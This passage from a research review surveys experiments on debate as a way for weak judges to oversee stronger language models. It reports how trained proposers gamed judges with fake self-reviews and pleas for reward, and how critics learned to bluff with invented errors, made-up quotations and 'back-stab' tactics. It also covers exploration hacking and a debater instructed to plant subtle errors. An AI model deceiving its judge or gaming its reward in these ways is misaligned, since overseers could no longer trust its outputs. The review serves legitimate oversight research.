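In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small open language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. They mostly used a model from Meta's Llama family with 1 billion parameters, but also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. The prover claimed that a particular answer was correct, broke the claim into subclaims and chose which one to pursue. Larger commercial models, rather than a person, judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

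The rewards differed from the zero-sum payoffs in the theory. The estimator was trained on the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the right answer. An estimator that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a true subclaim is penalised $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$. Guan and Hou rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. They updated the estimator at every training step and the prover at every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to each new version of the prover.

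Neither model learned much. Over up to 100 training steps, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured drift from the original model stayed almost flat. The larger models did no better, even though the 8-billion-parameter run took four days. In a debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

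Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria". Their results don't support the claim about exploitation, because the prover barely changed and so hadn't learned to exploit anything. There is also little reason to call the outcome an equilibrium. A full run of 100 steps contains only about 20 prover updates, so training may have stopped before anything happened.

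Guan and Hou also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The models struggled to break a claim into relevant pieces, an ability the theory assumes. The debates were shallow, the judges' verdicts were noisy, and no test contained a deliberately hidden flaw. They describe two comparison conditions, a model answering alone and a conventional debate, but give no results for either. They acknowledge most of these limitations and say that the experiment shouldn't count as a refutation of prover-estimator debate.

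It is still a useful warning about training. Learning from right answers supplied by a stronger model made the estimator's task easier than it would be in practice, but its probabilities still didn't reliably improve. A fairer test would start with models that can already split claims sensibly and estimate probabilities well, then measure whether competition makes the prover more honest. Guan and Hou propose something similar, beginning with subclaims whose truth a program can check.

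### What the guarantees cover

The theorems are about which answers win once both sides play well. A developer who wanted to rely on them would have to show much more, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

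1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

A debate theorem can support only the second claim, and only if people judge the final subclaims reliably. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if people always rated cheerful-sounding claims as probable. The prover could choose subclaims to suit that bias, and Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big issue.

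Training might not reach equilibrium if a capable model deliberately avoids a successful strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that withholds certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. The debates could then look settled even though the most substantive objections were missing. One possible test is to keep training the critic against a fixed proposer and see whether the proposer's reward falls, but Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

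The claim about harm depends on the setting. In the sketch, one copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then the developers reset it. The sketch excludes questions that depend on values and settings where one bad decision could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case along these lines today. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work of this kind neglects how older safety-critical industries manage hazards throughout a system's life.

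None of the four claims requires arguments to become more substantive during training. An estimator can play perfectly by stating well-chosen probabilities, without naming an error. The prover has a reason to offer better evidence, but until the estimator is good, it can also earn reward by correctly predicting which way the estimator is wrong, even on a subclaim that hardly matters to the original question. Few such errors are left to exploit at equilibrium, but a prover could spend much of its training looking for them.

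## Whether more skilled debaters lead judges to the truth

A developer who can't confirm that training has brought debaters close to perfect play might settle for showing that judges get closer to the truth as debaters get better at winning. If they do, training debaters to win at least helps judges, and debate should become more reliable as models improve.

To test whether more skilled debaters lead judges to the truth, an experimenter has to raise both debaters' skill together, so that they stay evenly matched, and see whether judges become more accurate. The experimenter should also check whether the debater with the true answer gains more from the added skill than its opponent does.

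Researchers usually measure debating skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Suppose a model has a rating of $E_C$ when it argues for correct answers and $E_I$ when it argues for incorrect ones. If two copies of it debate each other, the judge should choose the correct answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_C-E_I)/400}}.$$

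Accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. If training adds 300 points to both ratings, the model will easily beat its earlier version, but the judge will be no more accurate than before.

### Debates about a hidden story

Most of the evidence comes from debates on QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou also used. The experimenter assigns one debater the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge can't.

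In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran early debate experiments with people as both debaters and judges. Neither one turn of argument nor two significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better when they heard skilled human debaters argue both sides than when they heard only one side. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the 2023 team credited its success to longer, more flexible debates in which the judge could take part. The GPT-4 result suggested that the debaters' skill also mattered, but people and GPT-4 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test this.

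Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic then trained debaters by reinforcement learning, and described the results in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Earlier attempts at the company had struggled because models didn't engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. Software checked whether each quotation came from the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones. A debater's reward was the margin by which the judge favoured its answer.

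Training and best-of-N sampling both raised the debaters' Elo ratings. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the trained debaters were better at finding evidence. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. Training the judge on correct answers raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% across debaters of all strengths. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67%, so the debates added about 6 points to the untrained judge's accuracy and 11 to the trained judge's.

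Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the trend that Radhakrishnan looked for. They built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models without training any of them. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling, with another model picking the most persuasive draft. Others revised their drafts in response to criticism. After rating all 20 in a tournament, the researchers had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions.

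Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Judge accuracy rose with it. The pattern held for three different AI judges, although the stronger ones were more accurate throughout. With the most persuasive debaters, accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | No help | One-sided argument | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
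| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The last figure for people is an estimate from earlier readers of the same kind of question. Khan and colleagues had 21 screened judges work through 47 questions each. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

But when consultants argued without an opponent, the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive, because optimisation helped them more when they were defending wrong answers. This effect matters more now that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026.

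The truth's advantage may come partly from companies training these models to be honest, which may make them poor liars. If that were the only cause, optimisation should have reduced the advantage in debate, as it did in consultancy, but the advantage grew. It is harder to rule out that some of the apparent debating skill is reading comprehension. A debater's rating depended mostly on which language model it was, and better models understand the story better as well as arguing better.

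Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate existing debates. Then they repeatedly sampled two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, continued the debate to the end from each one, and trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

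The model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but their judge became no more accurate.

The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the debaters' improvement helped judges reach the truth. The fully trained model won 82.5% of the time against the version trained only by imitation, which corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. Judges' accuracy averaged 77% across all versions, and a rise of 4 percentage points around that level corresponds to only about 40 Elo points of extra advantage for the correct side. Most of the added skill therefore seems to have helped both sides equally.

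### Why hidden text favours the truth

When quotations are verified, a dishonest debater can still choose lines selectively and explain them misleadingly, but it can't pass off invented ones as verified. Khan and colleagues say that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

An example shows how this lets skill improve verdicts. Suppose 14 lines of a story support the correct answer and 6 support the wrong one. Some lines are more convincing than others, but the two groups are equally convincing on average. Each debater quotes one line, and the judge sides with the debater whose line is more convincing.

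In a simple example, 14 of 20 quotable lines support the correct side and 6 support the wrong side. Unskilled debaters each quote a random line from their own side, and the correct side wins half the time. Skilled debaters each quote the most convincing line on their side. Each of the 20 lines is equally likely to be the most convincing overall, so the correct side has that line 70% of the time. Accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 70% because both sides search better, even though neither answers anything the other said. The correct side would lose this advantage if the wrong side could invent an unlimited supply of quotations that passed the check.

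Khan and colleagues' analysis of errors fits this account. They read every debate in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak case from the debater arguing for the correct answer, usually because it had picked worse quotations than a more skilled debater would have.

When the judge can read a maths problem in full, debaters lose the advantage of having information that the judge lacks. They have to improve the judge's reasoning instead.

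### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the results carried over to other tasks. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. The other six covered subjects such as maths, logic and graduate-level science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

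Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the experimenters made consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge that simply answers the question is a harder baseline. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although they all did better still when they could read the article.

Without a hidden article, most of the benefit disappeared. On the text-only tasks, the results depended on the judge:

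- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than without it.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. They suspect that models have difficulty judging debates partly because companies train them far more to answer questions. Radhakrishnan's success in training a judge makes this explanation plausible.

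The 2024 team also rated five debaters of different strengths, using only their opening arguments. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, most clearly on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. So debaters can be more persuasive when arguing for the truth even without verified quotations. But on those tasks, this advantage didn't clearly grow with debater skill, and judge accuracy hardly changed. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found.

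Best-of-N, in which the debater writes four drafts and submits the most persuasive one, gave a similar result. It seemed to raise the debater's rating but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Researchers use best-of-N as a substitute for training that takes less compute, so Kenton and colleagues count this as a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method.

The benefit was clearer in cases where the stronger model would have chosen the answer itself. With no opponent, judges tended to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. An opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also led them to reject more correct ones. The net effect on a model trained this way would depend on how often it starts out wrong and what its critics learn to say.

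### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments remove the hidden text but keep human judges. Their debates concern facts about science and technology that most people don't know, and the debaters can't verify what they say. In the debate over 1970s policy on supersonic aircraft, one side points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had already banned civil supersonic flights over its territory. The other replies that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The reply is reasonable if its premise is true, so a reader who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which debater to believe.

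The paper's abstract reports a sample of 507 people and a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that rise comes from only 92 of them, who each read one debate and judged it alone. They chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy started below that because Carro and colleagues balanced the group between people with true and false beliefs about the general topic, and wrote the wrong statements to fit the false beliefs. Before the debate, the people with false beliefs chose correctly only 20% of the time.

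Accuracy started at 41%, below chance, so it would have risen to about 50% even if a debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. The final score of 57.6% is 53 correct answers out of 92, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before going on to discuss it, which gives a larger sample. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

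| What people read | People | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, judged alone | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |

Across the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is smaller than the headline figure, but it is better evidence because accuracy started near chance and ended clearly above it. Of the people who changed their answer, 70% moved to the correct one after a debate, compared with 47% after a one-sided argument.

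The one-sided condition is a useful but imprecise comparison. Its final accuracy was about 10 points below that of the debate groups, but with only 80 people, that difference could be due to chance. It also began with more people who held true beliefs, 48 against 32. The clearest result is that average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. People who judged a debate alone became more accurate and ended up less confident than this group.

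In a further test, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

The effect of debate on AI judges varied by model. Without assigned beliefs, the five commercial models chose correctly about 85% to 93% of the time before reading the debates. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly afterward, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. The models still finished well ahead of the human judges, but they had less room to improve because they already got most answers right.

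The smaller open models had the more basic problem of favoring whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose the true statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first, but only 42% when the same argument came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. A debater facing such a judge would gain more from speaking first than from making a better argument.

The researchers instructed the judge models to adopt false beliefs. Debate then made some judges less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy under a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they heard strong reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it responds to evidence.

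Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout, so they didn't test whether more skilled debaters would have helped. But their results show that the same arguments can help one judge and mislead another, so any relationship between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy probably depends on the judge too.

### What changed in the arguments

All of these studies score the judges' verdicts. Judges can become more accurate because debaters expose each other's mistakes, which requires substantive replies, but they can also improve without such replies, just by hearing the best evidence for both sides.

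Arnesen and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying what the judge saw. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately scores a one-sided case for each answer, and the experimenter combines the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither speaker has seen the other's.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side only | 68% |
| Each side separately, scores combined | 72% |
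| Both sides together, no replies | 75% |
| Debate, with replies | 77% |

Debate has a 9-point advantage over a one-sided case, and 7 of those points remain when neither side can reply to the other. The other 2 points may not come from the replies either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants hadn't. Single-round debates, which allowed no replies, led to equally accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

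One of the printed debates suggests why the replies added so little. The debaters disagree about whether a family in a story is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. Each quotes a character, then dismisses the other's quotation as a misinterpretation in almost the same words. The debater who says the trip is a business venture also cites as evidence the grandfather's complaint that a certain model of vehicle was never any good. A judge could confirm that the line is in the story without learning anything about why the family is travelling.

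The opening arguments may have improved more. By the end of training, debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. Consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer, although that figure varied a lot. Nearly everything consultants quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The debaters' gains carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained against. Across versions of the model, the correlation between win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests debaters learned something generally convincing, while consultants learned more about the weaknesses of one judge.

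Quoting more of the story makes an argument more substantive, since a quotation is specific and the judge can check that it is real. But a debater can add quotations without finding any flaw in what its opponent said, and Arnesen and colleagues didn't measure how many of the added quotations were relevant. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points, which suggests that some were, but the rise is small enough that many could have been irrelevant.

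## What training to win does to the arguments

The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained could improve by quoting more of a story the judge hadn't read. When the judge can see everything, a debater can win only through its reasoning and its manner of arguing. Two teams trained debaters under that condition in 2026. Wells, Velja and colleagues posted a research update in July, and Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published their results in August. Both teams used proposer-critic debate on maths problems. In both cases, the proposers' answers improved and the critics learned to bluff, but the teams differ on how much the bluffing matters.

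### The Google DeepMind experiments

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both debaters could reason privately at any length, but the critic's visible text had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

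On held-out problems, peak accuracy was 72.6% for the single-player baseline, 74.7% for debate, and 77.3% for training on verified answers, which serves as an approximate ceiling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, but that is a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison pools four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the ceiling comes from a single run.

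After accuracy peaked in the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC (the correlation between its verdicts and the truth) fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and MCC stayed stable for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that holds its level is more useful than one that briefly reaches a similar level and then declines. Debate took longer to reach that level because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

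One printed solution shows how the baseline went wrong. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible orders for typing whatever remains. The proposer notes that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could still be on the pile, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities, and assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But letter 9 may already be finished, or it may arrive when the secretary has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of $k+1$ places or be absent, so the true count is

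$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The proposer fills the rest of its solution with imaginary reviews, in which a critic checks each step and finds no flaws and a judge calls the argument easy to follow. Near the end, the proposer writes again that it wants to be rewarded. The real judge went through the same steps, made the same assumption and accepted 128. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained remarks like these, and by 60%, almost all did. Over the same training, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers with an opponent still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but they didn't learn to impersonate critics and judges.

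### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues also ran the training with a judge that had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict, so it was unlikely to solve the problems alone. Its MCC and the proposer's accuracy held up worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also answer the critique. With that rebuttal, accuracy almost matched what training with the normal judge achieved without one. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate, so the researchers suspected that how fast a judge declines matters more than where it starts. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

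In another test, the researchers told the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem privately, planting one subtle error and presenting the wrong result convincingly. Early in training, the proposer followed these instructions, but clumsily. One problem was to find the smallest $n$ such that $n$ and its square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root, all rounded down, are different numbers. The proposer worked through five cases, found that none was possible, and then gave 1024 without explanation. This is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. The correct answer is 4096. The judge ruled against the proposer. Later in training, the proposer stopped following the instructions and solved problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with the normal prompt.

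This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test. A model that learned to deceive in earlier training may be harder to change than one following a prompt. The reward also overrode the normal prompts. One told the critic that its first duty was to the truth and that misleading the judge would be a failure, but critics given that prompt ended up behaving the same way as those given the more adversarial one.

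In the most revealing version, both debaters were instructed to mislead the weakened judge. The critic made up arithmetic errors and other flaws, training didn't correct this, and the judge often believed the critic. The judge's verdicts were worse than with normal prompts, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

### A smaller study with harsher critics

Wells and colleagues found the same split between answers and verdicts with much smaller models. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and the weaker judge was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used the harder questions from MATH, a standard collection of competition math problems, and capped each piece of writing at 768 tokens, or several hundred words. They estimated the cost of 100 training steps at about $250, and reported results from only one random seed.

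The experiments compared two forms of debate with a single-player baseline, called consultancy, and with training on verified answers. The short form has one solution and one critique. The longer form adds a rebuttal and then a final statement by the critic. Proposal accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate scored between consultancy and training on verified answers. When Qwen itself judged, the differences largely disappeared, probably because it could classify the answers almost perfectly at the start.

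In the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. Accuracy still continued to rise. The Qwen judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, but the change was slower and less extreme.

The ranking of the methods is weak evidence. The team used a single seed, spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's, and did no run with an untrained critic to show what training the critic contributed. The finding that the verdicts got worse is easier to believe, because the researchers could see the cause in the transcripts.

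Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the choice of problems. Qwen could already solve most of MATH and judge solutions to it, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning. Other differences could also explain why one judge's performance held steady and the other's fell. The Llama judge is small, the DeepMind critics had tighter word limits, and the sharp fall that Wells and colleagues reported came in their longer debates, where the critic spoke twice. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

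### What the critics learned

Early in the DeepMind runs, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late in training they rarely did. Instead, they mainly attacked in two ways. The more useful was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, which sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. A critic can expect no votes if it concedes to a correct solution, so training can reinforce quibbling even if it wins only one vote.

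In a debate from 60% of the way through training, the proposer has to find every $x$ for which $\log_2 x$, $1+\log_4 x$ and $\log_8 4x$ form a geometric sequence. It correctly answers 64 and ¼, and checks $x=1$ separately because the first term is then zero. The critic makes a specific, checkable claim that the proposer contradicts itself when it rejects $x=1$, and calls this a "single, outcome-changing error". The claim is false, because $x=1$ gives the terms 0, 1 and ⅔, and no ratio turns 0 into 1. The judge works through the accusation and dismisses it.

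Critics facing the weakened judge relied mainly on bluffs. They made up quotations, claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capitals. When they did raise a valid point, it was almost always about a copying mistake. Allowing a rebuttal improved the proposer's solution and made the judge pay more attention to the maths, but the rebuttal also filled up with capitals and accusations. Even with the normal judge, critics allowed 150 words were more aggressive than those allowed fewer, and could occasionally dominate.

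The critics trained by Wells and colleagues learned to condemn every solution in strong, general terms, calling it incomplete or not good enough as a proof. In the longer debates, a critic would say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, wait for the rebuttal, and then call the solution wrong in its final statement. This tactic, which the researchers call a "back-stab", gave the proposer nothing to answer until it was too late. A condemnation that fits any solution has almost no substance, because it doesn't identify a step the judge could check.

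A lack of mathematical ability doesn't fully explain why the DeepMind critics didn't do better. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train one critic to classify a fixed model's solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by attacking or defending the solution, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

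Another of their experiments suggests why tricks spread easily. With only a fifth of the training problems, models trained on verified answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while models trained on the judge's approval showed a smaller gap. A weakness in the judge may be much the same from one problem to the next, whereas a method for solving one problem often doesn't help with another. A critic could therefore learn to bluff everywhere from a few problems on which bluffing works.

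Training also seems to stop improving the critics early. In Kenton and colleagues' matches between checkpoints, critics got better at winning for roughly the first 25% of training and proposers for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither side improved consistently.

### Why answers can improve while critiques don't

A judge that rejects most correct solutions grades poorly, but its scores can still work as a training reward if correct solutions score higher on average than the model's incorrect solutions to the same problem. Wells and colleagues had the model attempt each problem eight times, then subtracted the average reward of the eight from each attempt's reward. The update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

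Take the harsh judge from the earlier invented example, which accepts about 14% of correct solutions and no wrong ones. Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct and the judge accepts one of them. The average reward is $1/8$, so the accepted attempt gets $1-0.125=+0.875$ and the other seven get $-0.125$ each. Three of those seven are correct, and the update pushes against them too. But the four correct attempts have a combined result of

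$$0.875-3\times0.125=+0.5,$$

while the four wrong ones add up to $-0.5$. On balance, the model moves towards correct solutions.

The judge will accept at least one of the four correct attempts $1-0.86^4$, or about 45%, of the time. Otherwise all eight get zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Taking both possibilities into account, the average result is $+0.07$ for a correct attempt and $-0.07$ for a wrong one. More generally, if a share $c$ of the attempts is correct, the averages are $(1-c)J$ and $-cJ$, where $J$ is Youden's J, the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones. With half the attempts correct, different judges give these results:

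| Judge | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Average for a correct attempt | Average for a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 100% | 0% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Harsh | 14% | 0% | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Lenient | 100% | 90% | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fooled by wrong solutions | 60% | 70% | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Training with the harsh judge improves the model slightly more than training with the lenient one, even though the harsh judge rejects 86% of correct solutions. The fooled judge accepts far more correct solutions than the harsh judge, but training with it makes the model worse.

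*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same rule for training methods that also divide each result by the spread of rewards in the group. In its simplified model, where every answer is either good or bad, the probability $p$ of a bad answer changes at the rate

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive as long as the model still gives both kinds of answer, so bad answers become rarer when $J$ is positive and more common when it is negative. Dividing by $\sigma(p)$ also helps the harsh judge, because its rewards vary little. When half the answers are bad, its $\sigma$ is about 0.26, and the model learns at about 27% of the speed it would with an answer key.

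Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards suggest the same thing. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learning to program reached a peak unit-test score of 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 5% of incorrect ones. The peak was 0.896 when only the false rejection rate was raised to 50%, and 0.781 when both error rates were 50%. These figures come from a single seed, and the paper warns against concluding that one kind of error is generally less harmful. The errors were also random, whereas a critic can learn to cause errors wherever the judge is weakest.

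Debate training can tolerate a lot of empty criticism as long as the critic doesn't always win. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that rejecting valid maths answers deprives the model of something to learn from. In the example above, if the judge's acceptance rate for correct solutions fell from 14% to 1%, fewer than 4% of the groups with four correct attempts would contain any reward.

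In the DeepMind training, the critic learns from a different comparison, between alternative critiques of the same solution. Suppose the solution is correct, and the proposer keeps all eight votes after a concession, seven after a vague warning and three after an invented error. The critic earns 0, 0.125 and 0.625 respectively, so training favours the invented error. The solution is equally correct in all three cases, so its correctness can't affect which critique does best.

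When the solution is wrong, a critic earns more reward for finding the actual error than for bluffing only if the judge gives it more votes for doing so. If both take seven votes from the proposer, training doesn't favour the real error, which takes more work to find and helps on only one problem. The proposer can therefore keep learning from the gap between right and wrong solutions while the critic learns which accusations persuade the judge. Wells and colleagues compare critics across eight different solutions, so a critic can also do well by luck if it faces a wrong one. That adds noise, but doesn't reward accurate criticism unless the judge can recognise it.

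### Whether critiques have to be honest

Discussing their results, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't mind what the critic does, provided the proposer's first answer is correct and aligned with what the user wants. After training, they would keep only that answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. In their view, the protocol can be working correctly even if the critic lies, because a harsh opponent forces the proposer to produce a solution convincing enough to survive attack.

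This argument has some support. The experiment with two deceptive prompts came close to testing it directly, and the proposer's peak accuracy barely fell. Elasky and colleagues also found that when debate helped, it was mostly by keeping judges from accepting wrong answers, the error the team considers worst in training. Wells and colleagues accept that empty critiques might be tolerable if only the answers matter, but they still suspect the judge hacking may be their most important result.

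The danger is errors that the judge can't find without help. Suppose that, of 100 solutions, 70 are correct, 20 contain an obvious mistake and 10 contain a subtle one. The critic condemns them all in the same way. The judge still catches every obvious mistake, but accepts 14% of both the correct solutions and the subtly wrong ones. Its acceptance rate for all wrong solutions is $1.4/30$, or about 5%, so $J$ is about 0.09 and training improves the answers. But the improvement comes entirely from removing obvious mistakes. Once they are gone, subtly wrong solutions receive the same reward as correct ones and $J$ is zero. Only a critique that identifies the subtle mistakes could lower the reward for those solutions.

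In the DeepMind runs, accuracy levelled off below what verified answers achieved, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Empty critiques would produce this plateau, though nobody has tested whether they are the cause. A judge that can solve two thirds of the problems unaided can also make up for a lot of bad criticism. Debate is also meant for open-ended research and questions of judgement, where the judge may be much less capable unaided. Kenton and colleagues warn that on such tasks a judge may find it substantially harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible argument.

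Letting the critic lie may also affect the proposer, because both use the same parameters. Kenton and colleagues want debate mainly because rewarding a model for exploiting mistakes in its supervision could teach it to disregard users' intentions more generally. A critic that earns reward by inventing quotations exploits such a mistake. Their maths results show no sign that this spreads to the proposer's solutions, but they didn't test the trained model's honesty on other tasks. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but double the memory needed for the parameters.

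Another option is to stop training the critic, so that it can't learn to bluff. Kenton and colleagues found that preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In the best-of-N experiments in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, optimising only the proposer gave almost the same results as optimising both the proposer and the critic.

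### Proposed remedies

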